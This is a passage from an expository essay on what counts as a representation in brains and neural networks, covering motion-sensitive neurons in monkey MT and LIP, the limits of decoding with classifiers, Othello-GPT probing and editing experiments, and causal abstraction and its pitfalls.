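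Orlandi is less persuaded by the argument from the frog. Even if we cannot say exactly what the cells represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that our interests decide what they represent. The same device can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but its role in an aeroplane gives us a reason to say that it measures altitude there. Shea could say much the same about the edges that Visua uses to guide behaviour. Shea and Egan would both cite the correlation with edges to explain success, but they disagree about whether this correlation, used in this way, amounts to content.

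A commenter on Egan's summary argued that one cannot choose the relevant correlations without first interpreting the system as, say, a mechanism for catching prey. Egan replied that the thing to be explained does involve content, but the explanation need not. The reply is fair because scientists often explain something in terms quite unlike the ones they first used to describe it. But the abstract of *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* raises a different worry, that if content explains nothing, the main reason for positing mental representations disappears. Egan can answer that the internal structures are real and have causal effects, whatever we call them. Representational explanation would then be a distinct way of presenting a causal and mathematical explanation, not a distinct kind of explanation.

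Dupre suggests that the answer may differ from one capacity to another. Depth perception usually gets distances right, and this accuracy helps to explain what people can do. For speech, it may be enough to describe the computation and why the brain performs it. The Kanizsa triangle would presumably belong with depth, since the same visual system usually gets the edges of real objects right. PRO, a silent subject, would belong with speech, because no one perceives it correctly or incorrectly as they might the distance to a cup.

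## Motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys: information that is present and information that is used

People and animals usually judge correctly which way something is moving, but they can get it wrong, just as they can when judging how far away a cup is. Neuroscientists know where many of the brain's motion-sensitive cells are and can excite or silence them, so they can test whether an animal uses the information these cells carry.

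Much of this work concerns two areas of the rhesus monkey's brain. In the middle temporal area (MT), most cells have a *preferred direction*, meaning that they fire most when something moves that way through a certain part of the visual field. Neighbouring cells tend to have the same preferred direction. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), many cells fire when the monkey is planning to move its eyes to a certain place.

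### Exciting cells in MT

Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, excited MT cells while monkeys watched a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. The fewer dots moved together, the harder it was to judge their direction. The procedure had four steps:

1. The experimenters lowered an electrode into a cluster of cells with the same preferred direction, such as up.
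2. They showed the dots in the part of the visual field that those cells respond to. The dots moved either in the preferred direction or in the opposite one.
3. On half of the trials, in random order, they passed a weak current through the electrode while the dots were moving.
4. The monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets.

The current made the monkeys report the preferred direction more often, although the dots were no different. The team's longer 1992 report described 139 such experiments. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices in 89 of them, and in 86 of those the shift was toward the preferred direction. If the current had merely distracted the monkeys, they should have made more mistakes in both directions.

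Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) also found that chemical damage to MT made monkeys worse at the task, and that MT cells are sensitive enough to motion to account for how well monkeys do it. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready, and found that stimulating MT sped up choices of the stimulated cells' preferred direction and slowed down choices of the opposite one. The slowing suggests that the current acted as extra evidence for the preferred direction, which the monkey weighed against what it saw, because a current that simply triggered an eye movement would not have slowed the opposite choices.

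### Silencing MT and LIP

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared the two areas by recording from their cells and then silencing them (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*). Two monkeys kept their eyes still while a pattern moved for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report which way the pattern had moved. When recording from MT, the experimenters placed the moving pattern where the MT cells would respond to it, and when recording from LIP, they placed one of the targets where the LIP cells would respond to it.

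The team recorded from 157 MT cells and 200 LIP cells. MT cells began firing soon after the motion started and kept firing at a steady rate. LIP firing rates rose or fell gradually, and faster when the motion was stronger, as one would expect of cells that add up evidence until the monkey decides.

Katz and colleagues used *choice probability* to measure how closely a cell's firing followed the monkey's choices. Suppose a monkey sees the same ambiguous motion many times, and sometimes chooses left and sometimes right. We pick one trial of each kind at random. Choice probability is the probability that the cell fired more on the trial with the choice it favours. A value of 0.5 means the firing is unrelated to the choice, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

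Someone who had only these recordings would probably have concluded that LIP matters more to the decision. The experimenters then injected muscimol, a drug that stops cells from firing, and checked with nearby electrodes that it had worked.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to the direction of motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

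When the experimenters moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced MT cells do not cover, the monkeys did as well as before. So the drug had not just made them sleepy or inattentive.

The drug also had an effect in LIP, but on a different task. The monkeys saw two targets flash briefly and could then look towards either one. With LIP silenced on one side of the brain, they chose targets on the opposite side less often. In one session, the share of such choices fell from 56 to 31 percent.

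LIP activity might follow the monkey's choices because LIP receives a copy of a decision that other areas make. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* makes a similar point about two other areas, where choice probabilities may reflect signals that travel back from later stages of processing, in which case the cells' firing would predict the choice because the choice affects it.

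It is also possible that LIP normally contributes to the decision and other areas take over when it is silenced. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, so that the other half of the brain could help less, and silencing still had no clear effect. But *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports a later experiment in which silencing LIP biased the decisions of four monkeys. The bias faded within and across sessions, apparently because other areas compensated.

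Evidence from stimulation is mixed too. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which stimulating LIP changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction. They take this as evidence that the brain uses LIP's activity. Katz and colleagues object that a current in LIP can also excite connected areas.

So monkeys may still use LIP in these decisions, just as someone who takes the lift every day is using it even if they could take the stairs when it breaks down. But the experiments do show that choice probability is a poor guide to how much the animal depends on an area, since the area with the weaker correlation was the one the monkeys could not do without.

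### What a classifier can read

Researchers *decode* brain activity by training a classifier, a program that learns to tell from the activity which stimulus someone is seeing, and then testing it on activity it was not trained on. They train probes on artificial networks in much the same way. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise a common inference from such tests, which they call the *decoder's dictum*. According to the dictum, a classifier's success is strong evidence that the activity represents what the classifier picked out.

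The dictum has a reasonable motivation. If one part of the brain represents something for another, the second part must be able to read it. A very flexible classifier might extract information that no brain cell could, so researchers usually choose a linear one, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. A brain cell can do something similar with its inputs, which suggests, but does not prove, that the brain could read whatever a linear classifier can.

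Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy": they use any difference that helps, whether or not the brain uses it. Their best example comes from Seymour and colleagues, who scanned people's brains and tried to decode the motion they saw. The classifier was right 86 percent of the time with activity from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 65 percent with activity from the human counterpart of MT. Yet most cells in MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. The classifier may have relied on a slight bias in how V1 responds to different directions that has little to do with how V1 cells encode motion.

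Failure to decode information is also unreliable evidence that the information is absent. Dubois and colleagues could not use brain scans of certain areas to decode which face a monkey was seeing, even though recordings from single cells there showed that the information was present.

One might require that the activity predict behaviour as well as being decodable. Williams and colleagues found that they could decode an object's shape from two parts of the visual cortex, but only one carried clearer information when people answered correctly. This is some reason to think that people were using that part. Ritchie and colleagues consider even this evidence insufficient, because information that the brain does not use can be correlated with information that it does use. The LIP findings support their caution, since LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices better than MT activity did.

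They suggest using a psychological model to connect the pattern of activity with behaviour in more detail. A classifier draws a boundary between, say, patterns for animals and patterns for objects. On a standard model of decisions, people should respond faster to items whose patterns lie farther from the boundary, and two experiments found that they do. This is a stricter test than accuracy alone, but an area that only receives a copy of the decision might pass it. To rule that out, experimenters would have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

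### Information, usability and use

Pohl and colleagues separate use from several statistical relations that neuroscientists also count as evidence of representation. They define two of these by dividing mutual information by an entropy:

sensitivity = I(S; R) / H(S)

specificity = I(S; R) / H(R)

Sensitivity is how much of the uncertainty about the feature the brain state removes, as a fraction, and specificity is the fraction of the variation in the brain state that the feature explains. For the animal that met dogs and foxes at dusk, R carried 0.30 bits of information about which animal was there. H(S) was 0.72 bits and H(R) 0.88, so R's sensitivity was about 0.42 and its specificity about 0.34.

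*Invariance* means that the state does not vary with other things when we hold the feature fixed. Pohl and colleagues imagine looking for brain activity that represents an apple's ripeness. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red, activity that responds only to colour will seem to represent ripeness, so the experimenters need some ripe green apples. We cannot tell from these three quantities whether the brain uses the activity, because use is causal. Pohl and colleagues call use *functionality*, and cite the stimulation of MT as evidence for it.

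Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe three levels at which researchers in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy think about representation.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and every layer of an artificial network represents the network's input. This definition is enough for studying how information changes from one layer to the next. But it does not give a state any definite content, since a cell in V1 may carry information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and the texture of a surface. It also does not allow a state to misrepresent anything. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of a cup, even though their visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as before.

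At Level 2, the information must be useful for the animal's goals, or in a form that the rest of its brain could use, or both. A rat looking for food in a maze has little use for the detailed texture of the walls. The retina carries information about which object someone is looking at, but a simple readout cannot extract it until later areas have transformed it. By the data processing inequality, these areas cannot add information about the object, but they make it easier to use, and Level 2 explains their contribution in these terms.

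Level 2 also allows for mistakes. Suppose certain cells respond to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. At Level 1, they represent "face or socket". If we assume their task is to help recognise people, we can say they misrepresent the socket as a face. This resembles the appeal to functions in the frog case, except that here the researcher chooses the task. Baker and colleagues admit that Level 2 cannot settle which choice of task is correct. It also cannot show that anything uses the information.

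At Level 3, a state must make a difference to later processing or behaviour. MT qualifies because experimenters can change a monkey's judgements by changing its activity. At this level, researchers can explain how an animal actually does something, not just how it might. They can also trace a particular mistake, such as grasping at empty air, to the state that caused it. But Level 3 excludes states that have no effect yet. Someone may memorise the sound of a foreign phrase long before understanding it, and Baker and colleagues think Level 2 is better suited to studying how such a memory helps learning.

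They do not rank the levels, because different research needs different ones. This is sensible as long as researchers say which level they mean. But if someone claims that a monkey chose "up" because its brain represented upward motion, evidence from Level 1 or Level 2 is not enough, because the activity might have had no effect on the choice.

### Whether use is enough

Every link between the dots and the monkey's answer affects that answer. If an experimenter blocked the nerves to the eye muscles, the monkey could no longer report anything. These nerves also carry information about the dots. If the two directions of motion are equally common and the monkey is right 90 percent of the time, an observer who knows where its eyes move gains about 0.53 bits about the dots' direction. The activity in the nerves is therefore informative, easy to decode and used, but it seems wrong to say that it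 represents the dots.

Swapping the targets could distinguish these nerves from MT. Suppose a monkey that has learned to look right for "up" then learns to look left instead. Stimulating the nerves would move its eyes the same way as before. If MT's activity serves as evidence of upward motion, however, stimulating its "up" cells should now make the monkey look left more often, because the effect would depend on what the activity is evidence of rather than on a fixed connection to a movement. The swap would not exclude the retina, because retinal activity also affects the monkey's answer whichever target means "up".

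Baker and colleagues draw a similar distinction using the frog. A stroke might change how a frog hunts, but not because of what the damaged cells represent. If an experimenter stimulated exactly the right cells and the frog struck at a worm that was not there, the effect would match the content. In both cases a change in the brain changes behaviour, so we cannot tell whether a state's content matters just from the fact that the state has an effect.

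John Krakauer and William Ramsey think neuroscientists should demand more before calling brain activity a representation. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that Pohl and colleagues overstate what we gain by using the term, because we could predict and explain just as much by calling the activity a "causal mediator", a link between stimulus and behaviour. They think that whether something is a representation should depend on how higher-level computations use it. This extends Ramsey's earlier objection that many supposed detectors are only relays.

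The results from MT fit their description well. Upward motion makes certain cells fire, and their firing makes the monkey more likely to report "up". That is enough to predict what happens when experimenters stimulate or silence the cells, without mentioning content. As with Sperry's frogs, someone who follows Shea could reply that content explains the monkey's mistakes, such as reporting "up" when the current is on and the dots are moving down. But that reply requires the monkey to have a task at which it can succeed or fail, which is a further condition beyond the cells' activity being used. Use does not distinguish MT from a firing pin, though it may well distinguish MT from an area that only receives a copy of the decision.

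Katz and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show exactly what MT's activity represents. The monkeys kept their eyes still, so whenever the pattern moved, its image moved across the retina in a corresponding way. Silencing the cells would have impaired the monkeys' judgements whether the cells represented the movement of the pattern or of the image. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to make the two movements differ, for example by having the monkey follow a moving target with its eyes. The distality problem therefore remains even after an experiment has shown that the animal uses the information.

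### What scientists call a representation

According to Penn Today, neuroscientist Konrad Kording and philosopher Ben Baker trace the correlational notion of representation partly to the limits of technology. Early neuroscientists could do little more than record activity, so they said a state represented a predator if it occurred when the animal saw one. An article in The Transmitter contrasts this with cognitive science, where a representation is something researchers posit to explain thinking, such as an item that a model can combine with others to make a plan.

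Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers to test how researchers apply the word "representation". A very large majority said that cognition involves representations. They read short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to faces, and all participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether it was right to say that the activity represented the faces, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, processed them or responded to them.

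On average, the neuroscientists and psychologists accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about". For "represents", their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and most individual answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between agreement and disagreement.

Favela and Machery also varied the descriptions:

- It made little difference whether the activity was in a single cell or a whole brain area.
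- Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if the area responded only to faces than if it also responded to houses. Among neuroscientists the difference was not statistically significant.
- Adding that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether participants said "represents".
- When an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less reluctant to call it an error.

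Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs such as smoke, and that scientists may need to reform or abandon it. In a commentary, Richmond (2023) calls the strong conclusions premature, because a concept can be useful in science without sorting brain activity into representations and non-representations.

The descriptions in the survey were also very short, so a neuroscientist who neither agreed nor disagreed may have understood the word well and wanted more evidence. Learning that an area belongs to a network gives much weaker evidence that its information is used than learning that performance collapses without it. We therefore can't infer from the survey how the same scientists would describe MT after reading about the experiments on monkeys. The result about misrepresentation is harder to dismiss, since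 philosophers usually treat the possibility of error as essential to representation.

In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to place themselves on the three levels. Some thought about representation at Level 3 but published at Level 2, or thought at Level 2 and published at Level 1. Nobody published at a higher level than the one they thought at. The sample was small and far from random, but the pattern makes sense if many researchers care about use but can usually measure only information.

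In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa accept that scientists sometimes use the word "representation" carelessly, but argue that some imprecision is unavoidable at this stage and that more experiments will help clarify the concept. The dispute over LIP gives some support to their argument, because researchers could disagree about whether LIP's activity was part of the decision and still agree that silencing it was a good way to find out.

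## Othello-GPT: testing for a representation in a trained network

When neuroscientists silence part of a monkey's brain, they can rarely be sure how the rest compensates. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, set any unit to any value, and rerun the same input as often as they like. Since 2022 they have done this with Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, to find out whether it represents the board.

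In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Four discs start in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play on. One move can change discs in several directions, so the last few moves are a poor guide to which moves are legal next.

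Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a *transformer*, the kind of network behind modern language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor any description of a board. In games outside its training data, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 percent of positions, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

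Memorising games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

### Reading the board

Each of the network's eight layers produces 512 numbers for every move in the list. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify a square as black, white or empty from these numbers. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers, as linear classifiers do with brain activity. A nonlinear probe is itself a small network.

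| Squares read correctly, at the best layer | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| Nonlinear probe | 74.6% | 98.3% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in a nonlinear way. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had been trained to detect the wrong property. When they trained it to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, it classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly.

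The two descriptions of a disc differ only by whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black exactly when m = t. If the network's activity encodes m and t separately, a linear probe can combine them only into a score of the form

am + bt + c

To detect black discs, the score must be positive when m = t and negative otherwise. The cases m = t = 1 and m = t = −1 require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two cases where m and t differ similarly give c < 0. No weights can meet both requirements, however clearly the network encodes who owns each disc.

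Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". The rules are the same for both players, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for finding legal moves than the "black" and "white" people naturally use to describe discs. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) builds on the result and looks for further structure, since squares and colours are distinct concepts.

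### Editing the board

Suppose the first of three squares in a row holds my disc, the second holds yours, and the third is empty. I can play on the empty square because that traps your disc. If the middle disc were mine, that line would no longer make the move legal.

Li and colleagues made changes like this inside the network. They kept the list of moves the same but adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe reported a different colour for one square. They then compared the N moves that would be legal on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting both legal moves it left out and illegal ones it included as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network's predictions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

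Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. They took the direction that their linear probe associated with "mine", "yours" or "empty" on a given square and added it to the activity in each layer. The average number of errors was 0.10 after changing a disc's owner this way and 0.02 after removing a disc, compared with about 2.7 with no edit.

They also traced some of the steps the network uses to work out the board. Some of its *attention heads*, the parts that carry information from one move to another, draw only on the current player's earlier moves, and others draw only on the opponent's. After the first layer's heads have run, a probe can already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy. Another direction encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and subtracting it for one of those discs makes the network predict roughly as if that disc had not been flipped.

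### Information, and why a probe is weak evidence for it

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three tests for whether part of a language model represents a property. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate them for any system that performs a task. A state R represents a property P if it passes all three:

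- **Information:** R carries information about P.
- **Use:** The system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** R could misrepresent P.

If information means mutual information, the information test is far too easy to pass. The list of moves determines the board, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights will almost certainly give every input its own pattern of activity. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore work out the whole board from an untrained network's activity. A probe's score measures how easily that kind of probe can extract the information, not whether the information is there.

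Even with an untrained network, the linear probe classified 73 percent of squares correctly, compared with about 53 percent for always guessing "empty". Li and colleagues were not surprised, since random connections preserve some information about which moves have occurred. The nonlinear probe's accuracy rose from 75 percent with the untrained network to 98 percent with the trained one, and this increase is therefore better evidence that training made a difference than the 98 percent alone.

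A powerful probe may also learn the answers itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. For example, an experimenter gives every word in a vocabulary a random label and trains the probe to predict the labels from a language model's activity. The labels played no part in the model's training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label goes with which word. If the same probe does only slightly better at predicting parts of speech, its success there is little evidence that the model represents them. Control tasks did not settle how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues recount that researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy but never agreed on one.

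Even if a simple probe does well and passes its control task, the property it detects may have nothing to do with how the network performs its own task. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed that networks can encode properties that are irrelevant to the task they learned. Finding features that people can interpret doesn't guarantee that the network uses them for its task either, because in 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues reported such features in untrained networks.

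*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the success of the probes to playing Othello while something calls out legal moves, then finding two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your game. The grid naturally suggests that the caller uses the seeds to keep track of the game, but they could be a record that nothing uses. Testing this would require moving a seed and checking whether the calls change.

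### Use, and the shortcuts late in the game

The edits are equivalent to moving a seed, and they give good evidence that the network uses the board. Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time to see which affected a given prediction. For the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. For another network they had trained on championship games, where players choose moves to win, many other squares mattered too. We would expect this if each network used the board for the task it had learned.

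The network uses more than its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe read the entire board correctly with the earliest at which the network's legal moves were all correct. From about the thirtieth move of a game onwards, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to find the legal moves in a simpler way.

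Yet edits to the board still worked late in the game, leaving an average of 0.112 errors instead of 1.988. Perhaps the network computes a rough prediction in its early layers and uses the board to refine it later. In any case, passing the use test does not mean that every prediction depends on the board, just as a monkey might use a brain area to make a decision that it could also make without that area.

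### Whether the network can be wrong about the board

After an experimenter edits the network's state, the network can naturally be described as misrepresenting the board, although the experimenter caused the mistake. The moves have left a white disc on a square, but the network's state corresponds to a black one, and the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game.

Mistakes that happen without an edit are harder to identify, because when a probe's reading differs from the actual board, the error may be in the network or in the probe. The best nonlinear probe misread 1.7 percent of squares, or about one per board, while the network's top move was illegal in only one position in 10,000. Most of the misreadings therefore did not lead to an illegal top move, and many were probably the probe's errors. The rare positions where the network's top move was illegal are a better place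 to look. If the move would have been legal on the board as decoded by the probe, the network's state explains the mistake.

Some philosophers also require a system to treat its own errors as failures. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, and by the next layer the probe's output had returned to the original colour. A simpler explanation than self-correction is that the later layers recomputed the colour from the unedited activity they still receive from earlier moves, which doesn't require anything to register a mistake. The edits succeeded because Li and colleagues repeated them in each later layer.

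*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects more generally that a state is not wrong "by its own lights" if someone has to interpret it before it counts as wrong. A language model may predict the next word very well even when an observer thinks one of its states is inaccurate. The objection is weaker for Othello-GPT. Every move in its training games was legal, so predicting an illegal move is a failure at the task it was trained to perform. On Shea's account, a wrong state for one square can then explain the failure.

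This connection between misrepresentation and failure is close to Harding's reason for including the test. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the test, partly because a representation that is mostly inaccurate can still support reliable success at a task. The alarm in the rustling grass was such a representation. But Harding's test requires only that misrepresentation be possible, so the alarm passes.

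The same paper objects that Harding's tests apply only relative to a task. A state could represent a property while the network does one task but not while it does another, which makes claims about representation less general. This limitation seems acceptable for Othello-GPT, which has only one task, but it is more serious for a language model that people use for thousands of tasks.

### The whole board or enough of it

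Later work has mostly confirmed that networks trained on Othello moves encode the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 percent accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its model of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also treats the network as having learned a hidden model of the game.

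Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, dispute how much such networks learn. They trained networks to predict Othello moves and then trained them further on small artificial tasks. In each task, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, showed the network some examples, and checked how it labelled other games. If the network relies on the board, it should give two games the same label when different moves have led to the same board, and often label games differently when their boards differ.

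A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves had not made the network more likely to rely on the board in a new task.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal next. Quite different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and the networks tended to give such boards the same labels. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced still had the right legal moves. They conclude that the network often recovers "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

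These tests show what a network learns easily when retrained, whereas Li's and Nanda's edits tested what its states do while it predicts moves. A network could use a detailed representation of the board for one purpose and fail to apply it to another. But the result narrows what the state might be about. Training rewarded the network for predicting legal moves, and for that purpose a disc matters only if it could help to trap or be trapped. "Your disc is here" and "this square can complete a trap" are different contents, as "fly" and "food" were for the frog. Probes favour the first, since they can read nearly every square, while the tests by Vafa and colleagues favour something closer to the second.

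### Matching a network to an algorithm

Changing one square tests one part of a hypothesis about how the network works. Experimenters can test the whole hypothesis using *causal abstraction*, in which they compare the network with a simpler algorithm and check whether corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within one pair, same or different, is also the relation within the other. A natural algorithm has three steps:

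1. Let B₁ be "same" if the objects in the left pair match, and "different" otherwise.
2. Let B₂ be "same" if the objects in the right pair match, and "different" otherwise.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and "no" otherwise.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers copy states from one run into another. Suppose the first run shows two circles on the left and two squares on the right. B₁ and B₂ are both "same", so the answer is "yes". In a second run, the right pair is a square and a star, so B₂ is "different". If the researchers copy that value of B₂ into the algorithm's first run, its answer changes to "no". They then copy the activity that supposedly corresponds to B₂ from the network's second run into its first, and check whether the network's answer also changes to "no". The share of such interventions in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer is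 the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Some networks have separate units for each variable. For example, if x and y are the two objects' codes, one unit might compute x − y and another y − x, with negative results replaced by zero. The two units have equal values exactly when the objects match, so together they correspond to B₁. Trained networks usually spread each variable over many units that also carry other information, so researchers look for a *translation*, a mathematical function that converts the activity into new coordinates, with each variable having its own. For a network trained on this task, Geiger and others found that rotating the coordinates was enough.

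Geiger and colleagues argue that causal abstraction can also support claims about content. They assume that we already know what a network's inputs and outputs mean. If the activity corresponding to B₂ depends on whether the right-hand objects match, and the network uses that activity as the algorithm uses B₂, then the activity represents whether they match. It gets this content from its role in the algorithm. It passes two of Harding's tests because it carries the relevant information and the network uses it.

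The misrepresentation test is harder. Suppose the network mistakes a certain star for a square and so gives a wrong answer. We would like to say that it follows the algorithm above and has misrepresented the star and square as the same. But an algorithm that treats that particular pair as "same" matches the network perfectly. On that algorithm, the state means "same, or this star with a square", and it is not mistaken. This is the disjunction problem again, here in choosing between algorithms.

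Geiger and colleagues reply that the simpler algorithm may explain more even if it fits less well. A larger system might treat the answer as an error and correct it, which would bring the network closer to the simpler algorithm. Simpler algorithms may also predict behaviour better in general. Both are good reasons to prefer one description of the network, but neither is about what happens when we swap its states.

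### Every network matches every algorithm

The translation need not be a rotation. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that if any translation is allowed, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, under fairly weak assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each input must produce its own pattern of activity in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some pattern that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

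The reason is that a sufficiently complicated translation can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Since each pattern of activity belongs to only one input, the translation can assign that pattern the values the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, it can convert the new combination of values into a pattern that makes the network give the required answer. Constructing such a translation requires complete knowledge of both the network and the algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues compare the translation to an extreme case of overfitting.

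Their experiments show that researchers can run into a similar problem in practice. One task asked language models to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The two smallest models tested never learned to do this, but nonlinear translations still matched them to an algorithm that does the task. The match was perfect for randomly initialised models, which nobody would say represent who gave the mango to whom.

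The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but the searches did not always find one. On the task with two pairs of objects, one algorithm copied the first object and worked out everything else in a single step. The matches for this algorithm stayed at about 50 percent accuracy with every translation tried, probably because even the nonlinear ones were not flexible enough.

One response is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations, for the same reason that researchers prefer linear classifiers. In the experiments with names, linear translations matched the largest model only about as well as that model performed the task, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. Some networks may encode information nonlinearly, and allowing only linear translations would miss it. They call this the *non-linear representation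 dilemma*.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the broad definition. On their view, every such network does implement every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the translation to control the network as if it were running the algorithm. But most of these implementations explain very little. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning. If we say that a child who solves the task with shapes and faces is comparing relations, we expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. A translation put together from known cases gives us no reason to expect this.

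The experiments support this reply. When Sutter and colleagues tested their translations on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, the matches mostly failed. Li's edits did much better on a comparable test, working even for boards that no legal game could produce.

### Parasites among linear translations

Allowing only linear translations still leaves some false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* how a swap can appear to reveal a variable the network does not have. Their example is a language model that supposedly uses a singular verb after "man" and a plural verb after "woman", a rule no competent model of English follows.

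Suppose the model has a direction n that controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Now add a unit g, which is −1 after "The man next to the counter" and 1 after "The woman next to the counter" but has no connections to anything later. Both sentences need "is", so let n be −0.5 in both. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

u = (g + n)/√2 and v = (g − n)/√2

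For "man", u = −1.5/√2 and v = −0.5/√2. For "woman", u = 0.5/√2. If we copy the second value of u into the "man" run and leave v alone, then converting back gives

n = (u − v)/√2 = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5

so the model now says "are". The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb, but g has no effect on anything. The rotation has only joined a direction that distinguishes the sentences to another that controls the output.

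Sutter and colleagues found similar cases in real language models, using translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. One involved the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable that other researchers had proposed. Adding 27 + 64 requires carrying a 1 and adding 18 + 11 does not, so copying "no carry" from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a two-dimensional part of the activity in Llama 3.1 that reliably produced such changes. But when they removed it, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but more likely the model had not been using those two dimensions to add.

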